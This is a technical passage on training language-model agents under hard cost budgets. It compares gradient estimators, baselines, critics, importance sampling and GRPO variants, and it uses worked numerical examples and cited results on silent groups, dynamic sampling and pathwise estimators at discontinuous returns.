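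Chen and colleagues note that the gradient estimate is zero for every unsafe episode, which slows convergence. In their test, a simulated agent had to cross a square field with five obstacles. It learned one route in 40,000 episodes. To cover a range of trade-offs between safety and reward, they needed a smaller step size and up to 2,000,000 episodes.

### Baselines

A baseline lets overspending episodes contribute to the update, but the gradient estimate is still noisy when successes are rare. *SPEED-RL* analyses a group of $N \ge 3$ attempts in which the baseline for each is the mean return of the others. For $q$ below 1/4, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the inverse of the relative variance, is less than $4Nq(1-q)$. The proof gives a tighter bound of about $Nq$ when $q$ is small, so the group still needs at least about $1/q$ attempts for the ratio to reach 1. The preprint has carried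 a notice of an unspecified issue since September 2025, but the proof of this bound is short and correct.

A better constant baseline exists. Li and colleagues derive it by minimising the variance, and credit it to work going back to 1991:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

The baseline $\beta^*$ is an average return that gives more weight to trajectories with longer score vectors. When the return is zero or one, $\beta^*$ is the share of the policy's total squared score that comes from feasible successes. Using this baseline reduces the mean squared length of the gradient estimate by exactly that share. At $p = 0.5$ in the example, the share is 2.7%, so the number of samples needed falls only from 209 to 204, compared with 208 when the mean return is the baseline.

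At $p = 0.25$, using the mean return as the baseline takes 18.1 samples, slightly more than the 17.6 needed with no baseline. The best baseline takes 16.7. Feasible successes at this $p$ make close to the average number of calls, so their scores are small in magnitude and the best baseline is less than half the mean return.

A constant baseline can work far better in a very small problem. If the task is a single yes-or-no choice and only the rare option, chosen with probability $q$, succeeds, a baseline of $1 - q$ makes every sample equal to the true gradient. In this case, the rare option has almost all of the squared score. In a long task, failed trajectories also contain many choices with sizeable scores, so this method stops working.

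Computing $\beta^*$ exactly requires the norm of every trajectory's gradient. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) avoids this by assuming that each token contributes equally, so that the response's length can replace the squared norm. Li and colleagues find this assumption unreliable, since longer responses in a group often had smaller estimated gradients. They estimate the gradients from the model's output probabilities and use a different baseline at each token position.

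Their method reached a peak score of 28.1% on the 2025 AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model that could run code, compared with 18.5% for GRPO and 21.2% for the best constant baseline. It performed about as well with groups of 4 as with groups of 32. These are large gains, but the model was already solving a fair share of its problems. The new baseline depends only on the task and the token position, so at a given position in a task it has the same value whether the agent has four calls left or none.

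### Critics

A critic is a second model that estimates the agent's chance of success from the history so far. The training algorithm can then multiply each step's score by how much that step changed the probability of a feasible success. In the example at $p = 0.5$, a critic with exact probabilities reduces the variance from 0.134 to 0.0017, so about 3 samples are enough instead of 209.

The $(1-q)/q$ bound doesn't apply to this estimate because failures now carry information. When a trajectory overspends, the critic estimates how much each early call lowered the chance of finishing within the budget. Rare successes are therefore mainly a problem when the agent learns from final outcomes alone.

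Such a critic is hard to obtain. Estimating a probability $q$ from outcomes, with an error no larger than $q$, takes about $(1-q)/q$ attempts, the same number as before. A critic helps by reusing evidence from many updates and similar situations. It can also take the exact remaining budget as an input, and can use trajectories that went over the limit to learn how spending affects success. Training one remains hard in practice for language models. Li and colleagues call training a value model "notoriously challenging" and attribute this to the size of the token vocabulary.

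Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, add a critic to their earlier estimator. If the agent has been safe so far, they weight its action by the estimated probability of staying safe from then on. An episode that fails late therefore still contributes through its safe early steps. They prove that this reduces the variance of the weights, but not of the full estimate, which multiplies each weight by a score. They call the claim for the full estimate "merely an intuition". Each step's term does become less variable, but the terms are correlated, so the variance of their sum may not fall.

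With the critic, safety on the obstacle course converged faster and varied less over five runs. In a simulated moon landing with a speed limit and a safety target of 95%, the version with the critic stayed within the limit in 95.3% of test landings, compared with 93.3% for the original estimator and 89.0% for a method that constrains a cumulative safety measure.

On two simulated robot tasks, the critic version was safe in 94% and 99% of cases, compared with 89% on both for the cumulative method, which also got less reward.

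These results provide little evidence about very small $q$. Even with no safety constraint, the trained agents were safe in 80% to 84% of cases on the landing and robot tasks. On the obstacle course, the critic was also unusually easy to learn. It had only two parameters, and its input was the distance to the nearest obstacle, a simpler indicator of success than most agent tasks have.

### Importance sampling

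Training can also sample trajectories from another policy that finds feasible successes more often, and reweight them. If the sampling policy produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $Q(\tau)$, the estimate weights the product of the trajectory's return and score by $P_\theta(\tau)/Q(\tau)$. This estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling policy can produce every feasible success that the trained policy can.

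In the example, this works very well when the agent runs with $p = 0.25$ to estimate the gradient at $p = 0.5$. Feasible successes are then 24 times as common, each with a small weight, and the number of samples needed falls from 209 to 11. But estimating the gradient at $p = 0.25$ from trajectories sampled at $p = 0.5$ raises the number from 18 to about 5,000, because a few trajectories that use little of the budget get weights in the hundreds or thousands. Old data from a policy that used to exceed the budget has the same problem.

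Sampling with an action mask guarantees that every trajectory is feasible and that no weight exceeds one, but at $p = 0.5$ it only reduces the number to 124. The masked agent usually makes its fifth call about halfway through and must then take a series of free steps that the original policy would rarely have taken, so most of its trajectories have very small weights.

The weight multiplies one ratio per action, so small differences between the two policies compound over a long trajectory. Language models generate thousands of tokens in a single task, which makes a good sampling policy much harder to find than in a problem with one parameter. Li and colleagues tested importance weights for a different purpose, correcting small mismatches between the model that generates text and the model being trained. The weights reduced instability in single-turn reasoning but were less effective when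 the model used tools over several turns.

Another option is to change the task so that $q$ is larger. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a teacher's guidance on a few selected problems near the limit of its ability, so that it starts to solve some and training has successes to reinforce. The simplest equivalent for budgets is to loosen the limit temporarily. With 10 calls instead of 5, the agent at $p = 0.5$ has a feasible success 25% of the time. The gradient still lowers $p$, and 7 samples are enough. Training then has to tighten the budget in stages, because the best $p$ for 10 calls is too high for 5.

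## Groups in which no attempt succeeds within budget

Group-relative training compares several attempts at the same task, so it needs their returns to differ. Under the gate reward, a group of $G$ attempts has no feasible success with probability $(1-q)^G$. Every return in such a group is zero, so the group mean and every advantage are also zero. In the twenty-step example with groups of 8, 37% of groups have no feasible success at $p = 0.25$, and 96% have none at $p = 0.5$. Even with groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, 73% of groups have none at $p = 0.5$.

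Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if all its attempts get the same reward. Groups in which every attempt succeeds are silent too, but a tight budget makes them rare.

Because tasks differ in difficulty, more groups give no gradient than the average success rate suggests. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* and measure it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Their 9-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 32.5%. If all problems were equally hard, 56% of pairs of attempts would give no gradient. The actual share was 90%, since the model always failed on 57.5% of the problems and always succeeded on 22.5%. Training on a mixture of tight and generous budgets would similarly raise the share above what the average success rate suggests.

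Silent groups don't bias training if it skips the division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group mean then changes only the size of the average update, and that average already includes the zero updates from silent groups. When feasible successes are scarce, training needs at least about $1/q$ attempts, and in group-relative training this scarcity shows up as silent groups.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

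With $k$ successes among $G$ attempts, the standard deviation of the returns is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO gives each success an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - k/G}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

A lone success therefore gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. This value is the same whether the policy succeeds once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives a lone success an advantage of $1 - 1/G$, which is always less than one.

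Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a group equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average score of its successes and that of its failures. In Dr. GRPO, the factor is $\sigma^2$. Given the same difference in scores, a group of 8 with one success moves the policy 66% as far as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ therefore enlarges the updates from lopsided groups relative to those from evenly split groups, including when a group has only one failure.

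On a single task, this division does little harm. When $q$ is tiny, nearly every group with any success has exactly one, so the division multiplies signal and noise by the same number. The division matters more when a batch mixes different tasks. Suppose half of the tasks in the example allow 5 expensive calls and half allow 10. At $p = 0.5$, the chance of a feasible success is 0.48% with 5 calls and 25% with 10. The division raises the weight of the 5-call tasks, which have the noisier estimates, relative to the 10-call tasks by about 30% with groups of 8 and about threefold with groups of 64.

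A developer may still want the extra weight that GRPO puts on hard tasks. With very large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$ instead of $q$, so an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 tasks and one parameter per task, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of tasks to a 99% success rate, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may come from larger steps, because $\sigma$ is at most one half and dividing by it at least doubles every step. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to the local curvature of each task's objective.

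In language models, dividing by the group's standard deviation seems to have little effect when the reward is reliable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports GSM8K accuracy of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, and 52.6% with the standard method. The difference between methods is no larger than the difference between runs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that the division hurts when rewards are noisy and close together, but makes little difference when they are sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a matching result for agents, in which the minimum error of the estimate rises as the variance of the rewards falls. A gate based on an exact cost count and an automatic test adds little noise, so the division is probably a secondary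 problem for hard budgets, except with large groups and mixed limits.

### When returns barely vary

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for any one task, the length of the true gradient is at most a constant times $\sigma_R^{2/3}$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the return under the current policy. The gradient is therefore close to zero when nearly all attempts get the same return, even if that return is poor. The bound is loose under the gate reward. At $p = 0.75$ in the example, $\sigma_R^{2/3}$ is about 0.01, while the actual gradient is 0.000009.

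In three of the seven text-generation datasets studied, many inputs had low returns that barely varied, and reinforcement learning hardly improved them. Adam, the usual optimiser, didn't help because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a task with a nearly zero gradient still contributes negligibly compared with the others. GRPO's division does rescale each task separately, but when no attempt in a group succeeds, there is no gradient to rescale.

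Raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied outputs wasn't enough either. A short phase of supervised training on good outputs worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. For an agent with a budget, this suggests starting with supervised training on demonstrations that succeed and use little of the budget.

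A follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), proves that an accurate reward can still train a model slowly if the model's current outputs all score about the same. The gate reward is an extreme case because it matches the user's goal exactly but gives the same return to every attempt by an agent that always exceeds the budget.

### Repairing the optimiser

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested a hard limit in *DLER*. They trained two small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. They cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens and gave unfinished ones a reward of zero. Earlier work with this reward had lost accuracy, and they attribute the loss to the optimiser rather than the reward.

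They found that, before training, the mean variance of the 7-billion-parameter model's advantages rose as the token limit fell, from 0.29 at 16,000 tokens to 0.3 at 12,000, 0.32 at 8,000 and 0.4 at 4,000. They argue that higher variance makes GRPO's advantages more biased.

That argument is weak. A return of zero or one can't have a variance above 0.25, so the figures must measure something else. They could be standard deviations, or they could be computed from the advantages after GRPO's division, in which case the average is the share of groups whose returns differ. The proof in the appendix fails at its last step, which treats a factor of roughly one over the standard deviation as if it grew with the standard deviation. Group-relative training also gets its signal from variation within a group. If a shorter limit turns a problem that the model always solves into one that it solves half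 the time, the variance rises and the group becomes more informative.

Liu, Dong and colleagues still subtract the group mean, but they divide by the standard deviation of the advantages across the whole batch, so every problem's advantages are scaled by the same factor. This nevertheless helped. Under GRPO, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept falling as answers got shorter. With batch-wise division, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher than under GRPO at a similar length, though still below the original model.

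They also loosened GRPO's clipping, which drops a token from the update once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction. Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% kept more of these words in the update, and the model's outputs remained varied.

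Groups in which every attempt scored the same were common throughout training. At the start, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they all ran past the limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on nearly 40%. Liu, Dong and colleagues discard both kinds of group and draw new problems until the batch is full again, a method called dynamic sampling that they take from *DAPO*. Answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, without dynamic sampling, but when it was used they shortened quickly and then grew again to use more of the budget.

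Dynamic sampling fills each batch with informative groups, which makes each update less noisy. This is a likelier benefit than the one they suggest, which is that it keeps the model from overfitting to easy problems. Groups in which every attempt succeeds have zero advantages and can't directly pull the model towards short answers.

The table gives the average accuracy and answer length on five mathematics benchmarks. Laser is an earlier method that rewards answers for staying under a target length.

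| Training | Accuracy, 1.5 billion | Tokens | Accuracy, 7 billion | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7% | 10,499 | 68.0% | 7,747 |
| Laser | 54.6% | 4,882 | 67.9% | 3,209 |
| DLER | 56.7% | 2,466 | 69.7% | 2,405 |

These tests allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens. The DLER models also beat the other shortened models under hard limits of 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. But a stronger 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5% with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training data, which they consider too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by merging part of the weight changes back into the original model, which made answers somewhat longer.

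Finally, they kept the repaired optimiser and compared the hard cutoff with a cosine-shaped penalty, Laser's reward, and L1-Max, which comes from work on training models to meet a requested length. Laser's reward did better with the repaired optimiser than in its published form. With the repaired optimiser, changing the penalty only moved the result along the same trade-off between accuracy and length. The hard cutoff was competitive with the more complex penalties and needed the least compute to train with, because generation stops at the limit.

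This is evidence against the view that a hard objective is inherently unstable, but the setting was fairly easy. From the start, at least one of the 16 attempts succeeded within the limit on about half of the problems. The models also wrote a single answer to each problem, so they never had to divide a budget among tool calls with uncertain results. The comparison of penalties covers only the 7-billion-parameter model.

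### Training only on feasible successes

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes more of GRPO. It drops the division by the standard deviation, the group-mean baseline, and the penalty for moving away from a reference model, which leaves the plain score-function estimator. Correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens get a return of one and all others get zero, so the method amounts to supervised training on the model's own short, correct answers.

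The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy stayed about the same, at 59.0% before training and 59.9% after, while its answers shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. ThinkPrune, an earlier method that combines GRPO with the same kind of reward, reached 56.8% with 2,806 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.3% with 8,199 tokens before training, 72.8% with 2,454 tokens after training with the new method, and 69.7% with 4,188 tokens after training with ThinkPrune. Training the smaller model with the new method took about 30% of the time it took with ThinkPrune.

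Zhao and colleagues had to sample answers during training. When they generated them in large batches beforehand, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers shortened only modestly and its accuracy fell substantially. The weighting of the loss was just as important. Dividing each answer's loss by its length gave short answers too much weight, and training collapsed after about 250 steps.

They credit part of the gain to no longer penalising correct answers that run slightly over the limit. This can't be the whole explanation, since subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the gradient unchanged. The other simplifications may matter more. Dropping the baseline does little harm when successes within budget are rare, but a group with no such successes still contributes nothing to training.

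### Getting a signal from all-zero groups

Nie and colleagues replace the group mean with a fixed reference, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other attempts in the group. This is the same as using a baseline of one half and doubling the step. In a group without a success, the update makes all the sampled attempts less likely. Nie and colleagues prove that the average contribution of such groups points in a direction that increases the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds.

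With groups of 4 on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8%, averaged over seven runs. Training with the group mean and GRPO's division reached 28.4%. In a logged run of that method, 54.75% of groups had no successes and 14.5% had only successes. With groups of 8, the gap was much smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%.

A larger share of groups with mixed outcomes can't easily explain these results on its own. For a given policy, going from 4 attempts to 8 can at most double that share, yet the gain from group-mean training rose from 3 percentage points to 56. Progress may compound, since a model that has begun to improve on hard problems produces more mixed groups.

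A reference of one half is also a poor choice when successes are very rare. At $p = 0.5$ in the example, it raises the number of samples needed from 209 to about 1,950, because every failure now adds noise. Updates from all-zero groups are correct on average, but each individual update is mostly noise.

Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) instead let the model retry after a failed attempt. In *ReAPO*, the failed answer stays in the model's context, followed by a message that it is wrong and a request to try something else. Each attempt gets its own advantage, so training can reinforce a successful retry without rewarding the failure before it. A model with 0.6 billion parameters trained this way did better on first attempts than models trained using GRPO with twice the group size or twice the training steps. It matched their best accuracy with 39% and 31% fewer generated tokens, respectively.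 Under a hard budget, each retry would need its own budget, and the message could include how far the agent exceeded the last one.

Two earlier methods change how training uses a group in which every answer failed. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) penalises failed answers more heavily if the model was confident in them. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one of the failed answers with an earlier correct answer to the same problem. With a budget, that earlier answer would also have to fit within the limit.

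A more finely graded return can also make returns differ within a group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, recommends "a reward with a range" and advises developers to log the share of silent groups from the first step. If overspending scores −1 and a failure within the budget scores zero, a group can have mixed returns without any feasible success. In the example with groups of 8, this scoring cuts the share of silent groups at $p = 0.25$ from 37% to 0.4%. At $p = 0.5$ the share falls only from 96% to 85%, because usually all eight attempts overspend. Lamb and colleagues point out that overspending trajectories, which get no credit from the gate, can still show how to solve the task. That information is most useful when feasible successes are rare.

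### What resampling costs

Dynamic sampling needs extra attempts to fill its batches. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) gives the total needed as the number of attempts in the batch divided by the share of groups that are mixed. In the example with groups of 8, one mixed group takes about 13 attempts at $p = 0.25$ and 212 at $p = 0.5$, which is close to $1/q = 208$. Resampling makes each update less noisy, but it takes more sampling time when successes are rare.

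Published training curves may not show the extra sampling these groups require. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that papers on dynamic sampling usually count learning steps, while the number of sampling steps may be five times as high. Bay and Yearick estimate from published results for an 8-billion-parameter model that, on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of 8 would give no learning signal. With groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%. When an agent's tool calls cost money, these wasted attempts can be expensive.

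Some methods reduce the waste. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* stops sampling a task once its outcomes differ, or once a run of identical outcomes makes a mixed group unlikely. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), which trains web-search agents, weighs the expected spread of a question's results against the resources needed to attempt it. Resampling doesn't always help. In one comparison in *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), average accuracy was 70.6% with resampling and 71.2% without it.

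Discarding groups with no successes, without replacing them, can make training worse. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested this on a task where about 90% of groups had no successes at first, and GRPO performed substantially worse. GRPO's loss included a penalty for moving away from the policy that had generated the samples, so these groups still limited how far the policy moved when training reused them.

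Filtering also changes which tasks fill the batch. Suppose again that half of the tasks allow 5 expensive calls and half allow 10. At $p = 0.5$, 3.8% of the 5-call groups contain both successes and failures, compared with 90% of the 10-call groups, so 5-call tasks make up only 4% of the refilled batch. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji et al., 2026) reports a similar shift among puzzles, where visual-pattern puzzles produced many more groups with no gradient than logic puzzles did and ended up with less than their intended share of the batch.

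This drift doesn't by itself change the average direction of training. Silent groups contributed nothing before the filtering either, so the imbalance already existed, and refilling the batch from the same pool only multiplies the average update by a constant.

Ramesh and colleagues correct this imbalance by sampling each kind of task until it reaches its intended share of mixed groups. They also give more weight to tasks on which the model is weak or slow to improve. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO and at least 6 points higher than with DAPO.

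Restoring the shares changes the objective. In the example, making tight budgets half of the batch again would multiply their weight relative to generous ones by about 24 and use about 96% of all attempts on them. Ramesh and colleagues also cap the number of resampling rounds. At $p = 0.75$, a single mixed group under the tight budget would take about a million attempts, so training would reach any practical cap first and continue almost entirely on the generous budget.

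## What the jump at the budget does to the gradient

Zhang and colleagues also object that the jump at the budget lets rare "near-boundary" events dominate the gradient estimates. This is true of some estimators but mostly false of the score-function estimator, the one developers use to train language models.

### A smooth average of a return that jumps

In the twenty-step example, a successful trajectory's return drops from one to zero when it makes a sixth expensive call. The hard objective, which is the expected return, is still continuous in $p$, because training changes only the probabilities of trajectories, and these are polynomials in $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51, for example, lowers the share of feasible trajectories from 2.07% to 1.66%. The objective can still become steep when the policy is nearly deterministic.

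Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give the equivalent result for robots with continuous actions. If the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the noise smooths the expected cost, making it differentiable even where the cost or the physics jumps. A probability isn't always differentiable, and *Differentiability and Approximation of Probability Functions under Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) proves conditions under which it is when the noise is drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

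This smoothness depends on each trajectory having a fixed cost, which is true for limits on money, tokens and tool calls but not for some other limits. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, train a small model to solve mathematics problems while limiting how far its word probabilities diverge from a larger model's. That divergence depends on the small model's parameters, so the cost of the same text changes during training. When a text's cost crosses the limit, the expected return jumps by the probability of that text times the change in its return.

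Zimmer and colleagues differentiate the return as if feasibility were locally constant, which leaves out these crossings. They justify this partly by noting that a trajectory rarely hits the limit exactly, but the size of the omitted effect depends on how many trajectories lie close to the limit and move across it. They also assume the best policy stays strictly within the limit, which makes the omission harmless only at the end of training. The omission doesn't seem to have done much harm in practice, since their method met the limit more often than baselines with a fixed penalty on divergence.

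### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator does not differentiate the return. A success with five expensive calls, the most the budget allows, has a return of one, the same as a success with one expensive call. At $p = 0.5$ their scores are −5 and −9 respectively, so successes at the limit move the policy least of all feasible successes.

Trajectories at the limit still supply 73% of the gradient at $p = 0.5$, because they make up 77% of feasible successes. The policy makes ten calls on average, so when it stays within the budget, it usually uses all five calls. At $p = 0.1$, only 8% of feasible successes use all five. The influence of near-limit trajectories therefore depends on how the policy's usual number of calls compares with the budget.

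Softening the jump tests whether its steepness causes noise. Suppose a success earns full credit for up to four calls, two thirds for five, one third for six and nothing for more. At $p = 0.5$, the number of samples at which the noise equals the gradient falls from 209, with the hard limit at five calls, to 89. Moving the hard limit to six calls instead lowers the number more, to 63, even though the jump is as sharp as before. Both changes help because they give credit to some of the six-call trajectories, which are far more common than five-call ones.

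Suh and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's variance that supports the same conclusion. With $N$ sampled trajectories,

$$\operatorname{Var} \;\le\; \frac{B_V^2\,B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{H\,n_a}{\sigma^2},$$

where $B_V$ is the largest possible size of the return, $B_\pi$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the actions, $H$ is the number of steps, $n_a$ is the number of action dimensions and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the actions. The slope of the return does not appear. Under the gate reward $B_V$ is one, however abrupt the limit. The bound concerns absolute variance, so it is compatible with the high relative variance that comes from rare feasible successes.

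### The gradient as a boundary quantity

There is an exact sense in which the limit determines the gradient. Suppose that $p$ rises by a tiny amount $\delta$. At each step, the agent then has an extra chance $\delta$ of making an expensive call instead of a free one. That switch breaks the budget only if the agent makes exactly $K$ expensive calls in the other $T - 1$ steps. With fewer, it can afford one more, and with more, it has already overspent. Adding up the $T$ steps gives

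$$\frac{d}{dp}\,P(n \le K) = -\,T \cdot P(\text{exactly } K \text{ calls in the other } T-1 \text{ steps}).$$

With $T = 20$, $K = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, the probability on the right is 2.2% and the derivative is −0.44. If $p$ rises by one percentage point, the share of feasible trajectories falls by about 0.44 points.

This identity suggests a different estimator, which samples 19 steps and records −20 if they contain exactly five expensive calls and zero otherwise. Its samples are nonzero with probability $\beta = 0.022$, so its relative variance is $1/\beta - 1$, or about 44. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for any gradient estimate that is zero except in a rare event.

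The score-function estimator of the same derivative needs about 48 samples, so the two are almost equally noisy. A better boundary estimator uses all 20 steps of each trajectory and counts the single decisions that would have changed whether it was feasible. In a trajectory with five expensive calls, another one at any of the 15 free steps would have exceeded the budget. In a trajectory with six, replacing any one of them with a free step would have made the trajectory feasible. This estimator needs about 23 samples. At $p = 0.25$, where feasibility is common, it has no advantage over the score-function estimator, and both need about two samples.

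The estimators also compute the same derivative from different trajectories, so which trajectories dominate depends on the estimator, not the gradient. At $p = 0.5$, two thirds of the derivative in the score-function estimator without a baseline comes from trajectories with five calls, a quarter from those with four, and none from those that overspend. In the boundary estimator, half comes from trajectories with five calls and half from those with six.

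### Pathwise estimators miss the jump

A pathwise estimator keeps the random draws fixed and differentiates the return with respect to the parameters. It needs a return that changes gradually with the parameters, which rules it out for most language-model agents. In the twenty-step example, the agent could draw a random number between zero and one at each step and make an expensive call if it is below $p$. A tiny change in $p$ then almost never changes any decision, so the derivative of every sampled trajectory's cost is zero, even without a budget.

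A continuous example shows what the budget adds. Suppose an agent's spending $C$ is normally distributed around a mean $\theta$ with a standard deviation of $1. Each dollar adds five percentage points to the chance of success, the budget is $5, and the return is the chance of success if the spending is within budget and zero otherwise. With $f$ as the probability density of $C$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{0.05\,P(C \le 5)}_{\text{gain from spending more}} \;-\; \underbrace{0.25\,f(5)}_{\text{loss at the limit}}.$$

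The loss is the return at the limit, 0.25, times the rate at which trajectories cross it. At a mean of $5, the gain is 0.025 and the loss is about 0.100, so the true gradient is −0.075 and the agent should spend less. A pathwise estimator has a slope of 0.05 on feasible trajectories and zero on the others, so it averages +0.025 and trains the agent to spend more. The best mean is about $3.74, but this estimator would push the mean past it and over the limit.

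Statisticians call the missing part a surface integral, because with several random variables the limit is a surface in the space of possible outcomes. *Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach* (2025) shows that this integral arises whenever the region of integration moves with the parameter, and that it is hard to compute in general. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) gives an efficient estimate when the surface is flat. A budget on total cost gives a flat surface if the policy draws each step's cost directly, because the surface is then $c_1 + \dots + c_T = B$. The surface usually isn't flat if later costs depend in complicated ways on earlier events.

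More samples don't correct the pathwise estimate, and its low variance can make it look reliable. In Suh and colleagues' simplest example, where the return jumps once from zero to one, every pathwise sample is zero and so is the measured variance. Some methods average the pathwise and score-function estimates, giving more weight to the one with less variance. In the spending example, this rule would put 94% of the weight on the pathwise estimate, and the combined gradient would still have the wrong sign.

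Suh and colleagues found similar failures in simulated physics. In one task, a ball has to hit a hinged bar and transfer as much angular momentum to it as possible. The reward rises as the ball strikes further along the bar, then collapses when the ball misses. Pathwise gradients pushed the ball past the end of the bar, and training never recovered. In a tennis task with 21 parameters and 200 steps, the policy trained with pathwise gradients still missed many balls at the end of training. The score-function estimator succeeded in both tasks.

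Their remedy also combines the two estimates, but limits the pathwise weight when they disagree too much. Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that pathwise gradients stall at real jumps, but found that the remedy's main setting had to range from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. Their own method checks whether the returns vary more than the measured slopes can explain, which would suggest a hidden jump, and if so uses the score-function estimator instead. It worked about as well or better with one setting for all tasks.

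Jumps were less of a problem on three standard robot tasks. Choosing the weights by variance at each step was enough without detecting jumps, even after Onoda and colleagues made the contacts 10 times stiffer in one task and 50 times stiffer in another. The tennis and momentum tasks are still the closer comparison for a hard budget, because a gate reward has a true jump, while even a stiff contact is continuous.

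### Estimators that use a thin band

One way to recover the missing term is to replace the jump with a steep ramp and differentiate. The derivative is zero outside the ramp and very large inside it. Similarly, a finite-difference estimate compares two runs of the task with the same random draws and slightly different parameters, and the runs differ in feasibility only when exactly one crosses the limit.

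Much of the theory comes from finance, where an option may pay a fixed sum if a share price ends above some level and nothing otherwise. Hong and Liu (2010), in *Pathwise Estimation of Probability Sensitivities Through Terminating or Steady-State Simulations*, design a pathwise estimator for probabilities, and Liu and Hong (2011), in *Kernel Estimation of the Greeks for Options with Discontinuous Payoffs*, extend the pathwise method to payoffs that jump. For a continuous cost, the derivative they need has the form

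$$\frac{d}{d\theta}P(C \le B) = -f(B)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{dC}{d\theta}\,\Big|\,C = B\right].$$

The expectation covers only trajectories whose total resource use is exactly $B$, which have probability zero. A kernel estimator therefore averages over trajectories in a narrow band around $B$, often giving more weight to those closer to $B$.

In the spending example, a ramp, a finite difference and a simple kernel with equal weights all give the same estimate if their bands have the same width $w$. A trajectory inside the band contributes $-1/w$ and any other contributes zero. The table shows the result for the feasibility gradient at a mean of $5.

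| Width of the band | Trajectories inside it | Samples needed | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 0.8% | 124 | under 0.01% |
| $0.20 | 8% | 12 | 0.2% |
| $1.00 | 38% | 1.6 | 4% |
| $2.00 | 68% | 0.5 | 14% |

Zhang and colleagues' claim is right for these estimators. Only trajectories near the limit contribute to the estimate, and the variance grows like $1/w$ as the band narrows. Suh and colleagues derive this growth for simulators that replace the jump in friction with a steep ramp. When the band is thin, a small batch will usually contain no trajectory inside it, so the estimated gradient and its measured variance are both zero. They call this "empirical bias". The boundary estimator at $p = 0.5$ has the same problem, since 84% of batches of eight would contain only zeros. The score-function estimator under the gate reward also has it when feasible successes are rare, though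 in that case the width of the jump is irrelevant.

The band can't be too wide either, because the average over a wide band differs from the value at the limit. With $N$ samples, the best width shrinks like $N^{-1/5}$. The error then shrinks like $N^{-2/5}$, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ for the score-function estimator, so cutting it tenfold takes about 316 times as many samples instead of 100. *Kernel estimation of Greek weights by parameter randomization* (2007) shows that more elaborate kernels can come as close as desired to the $N^{-1/2}$ rate, but the width still needs careful tuning.

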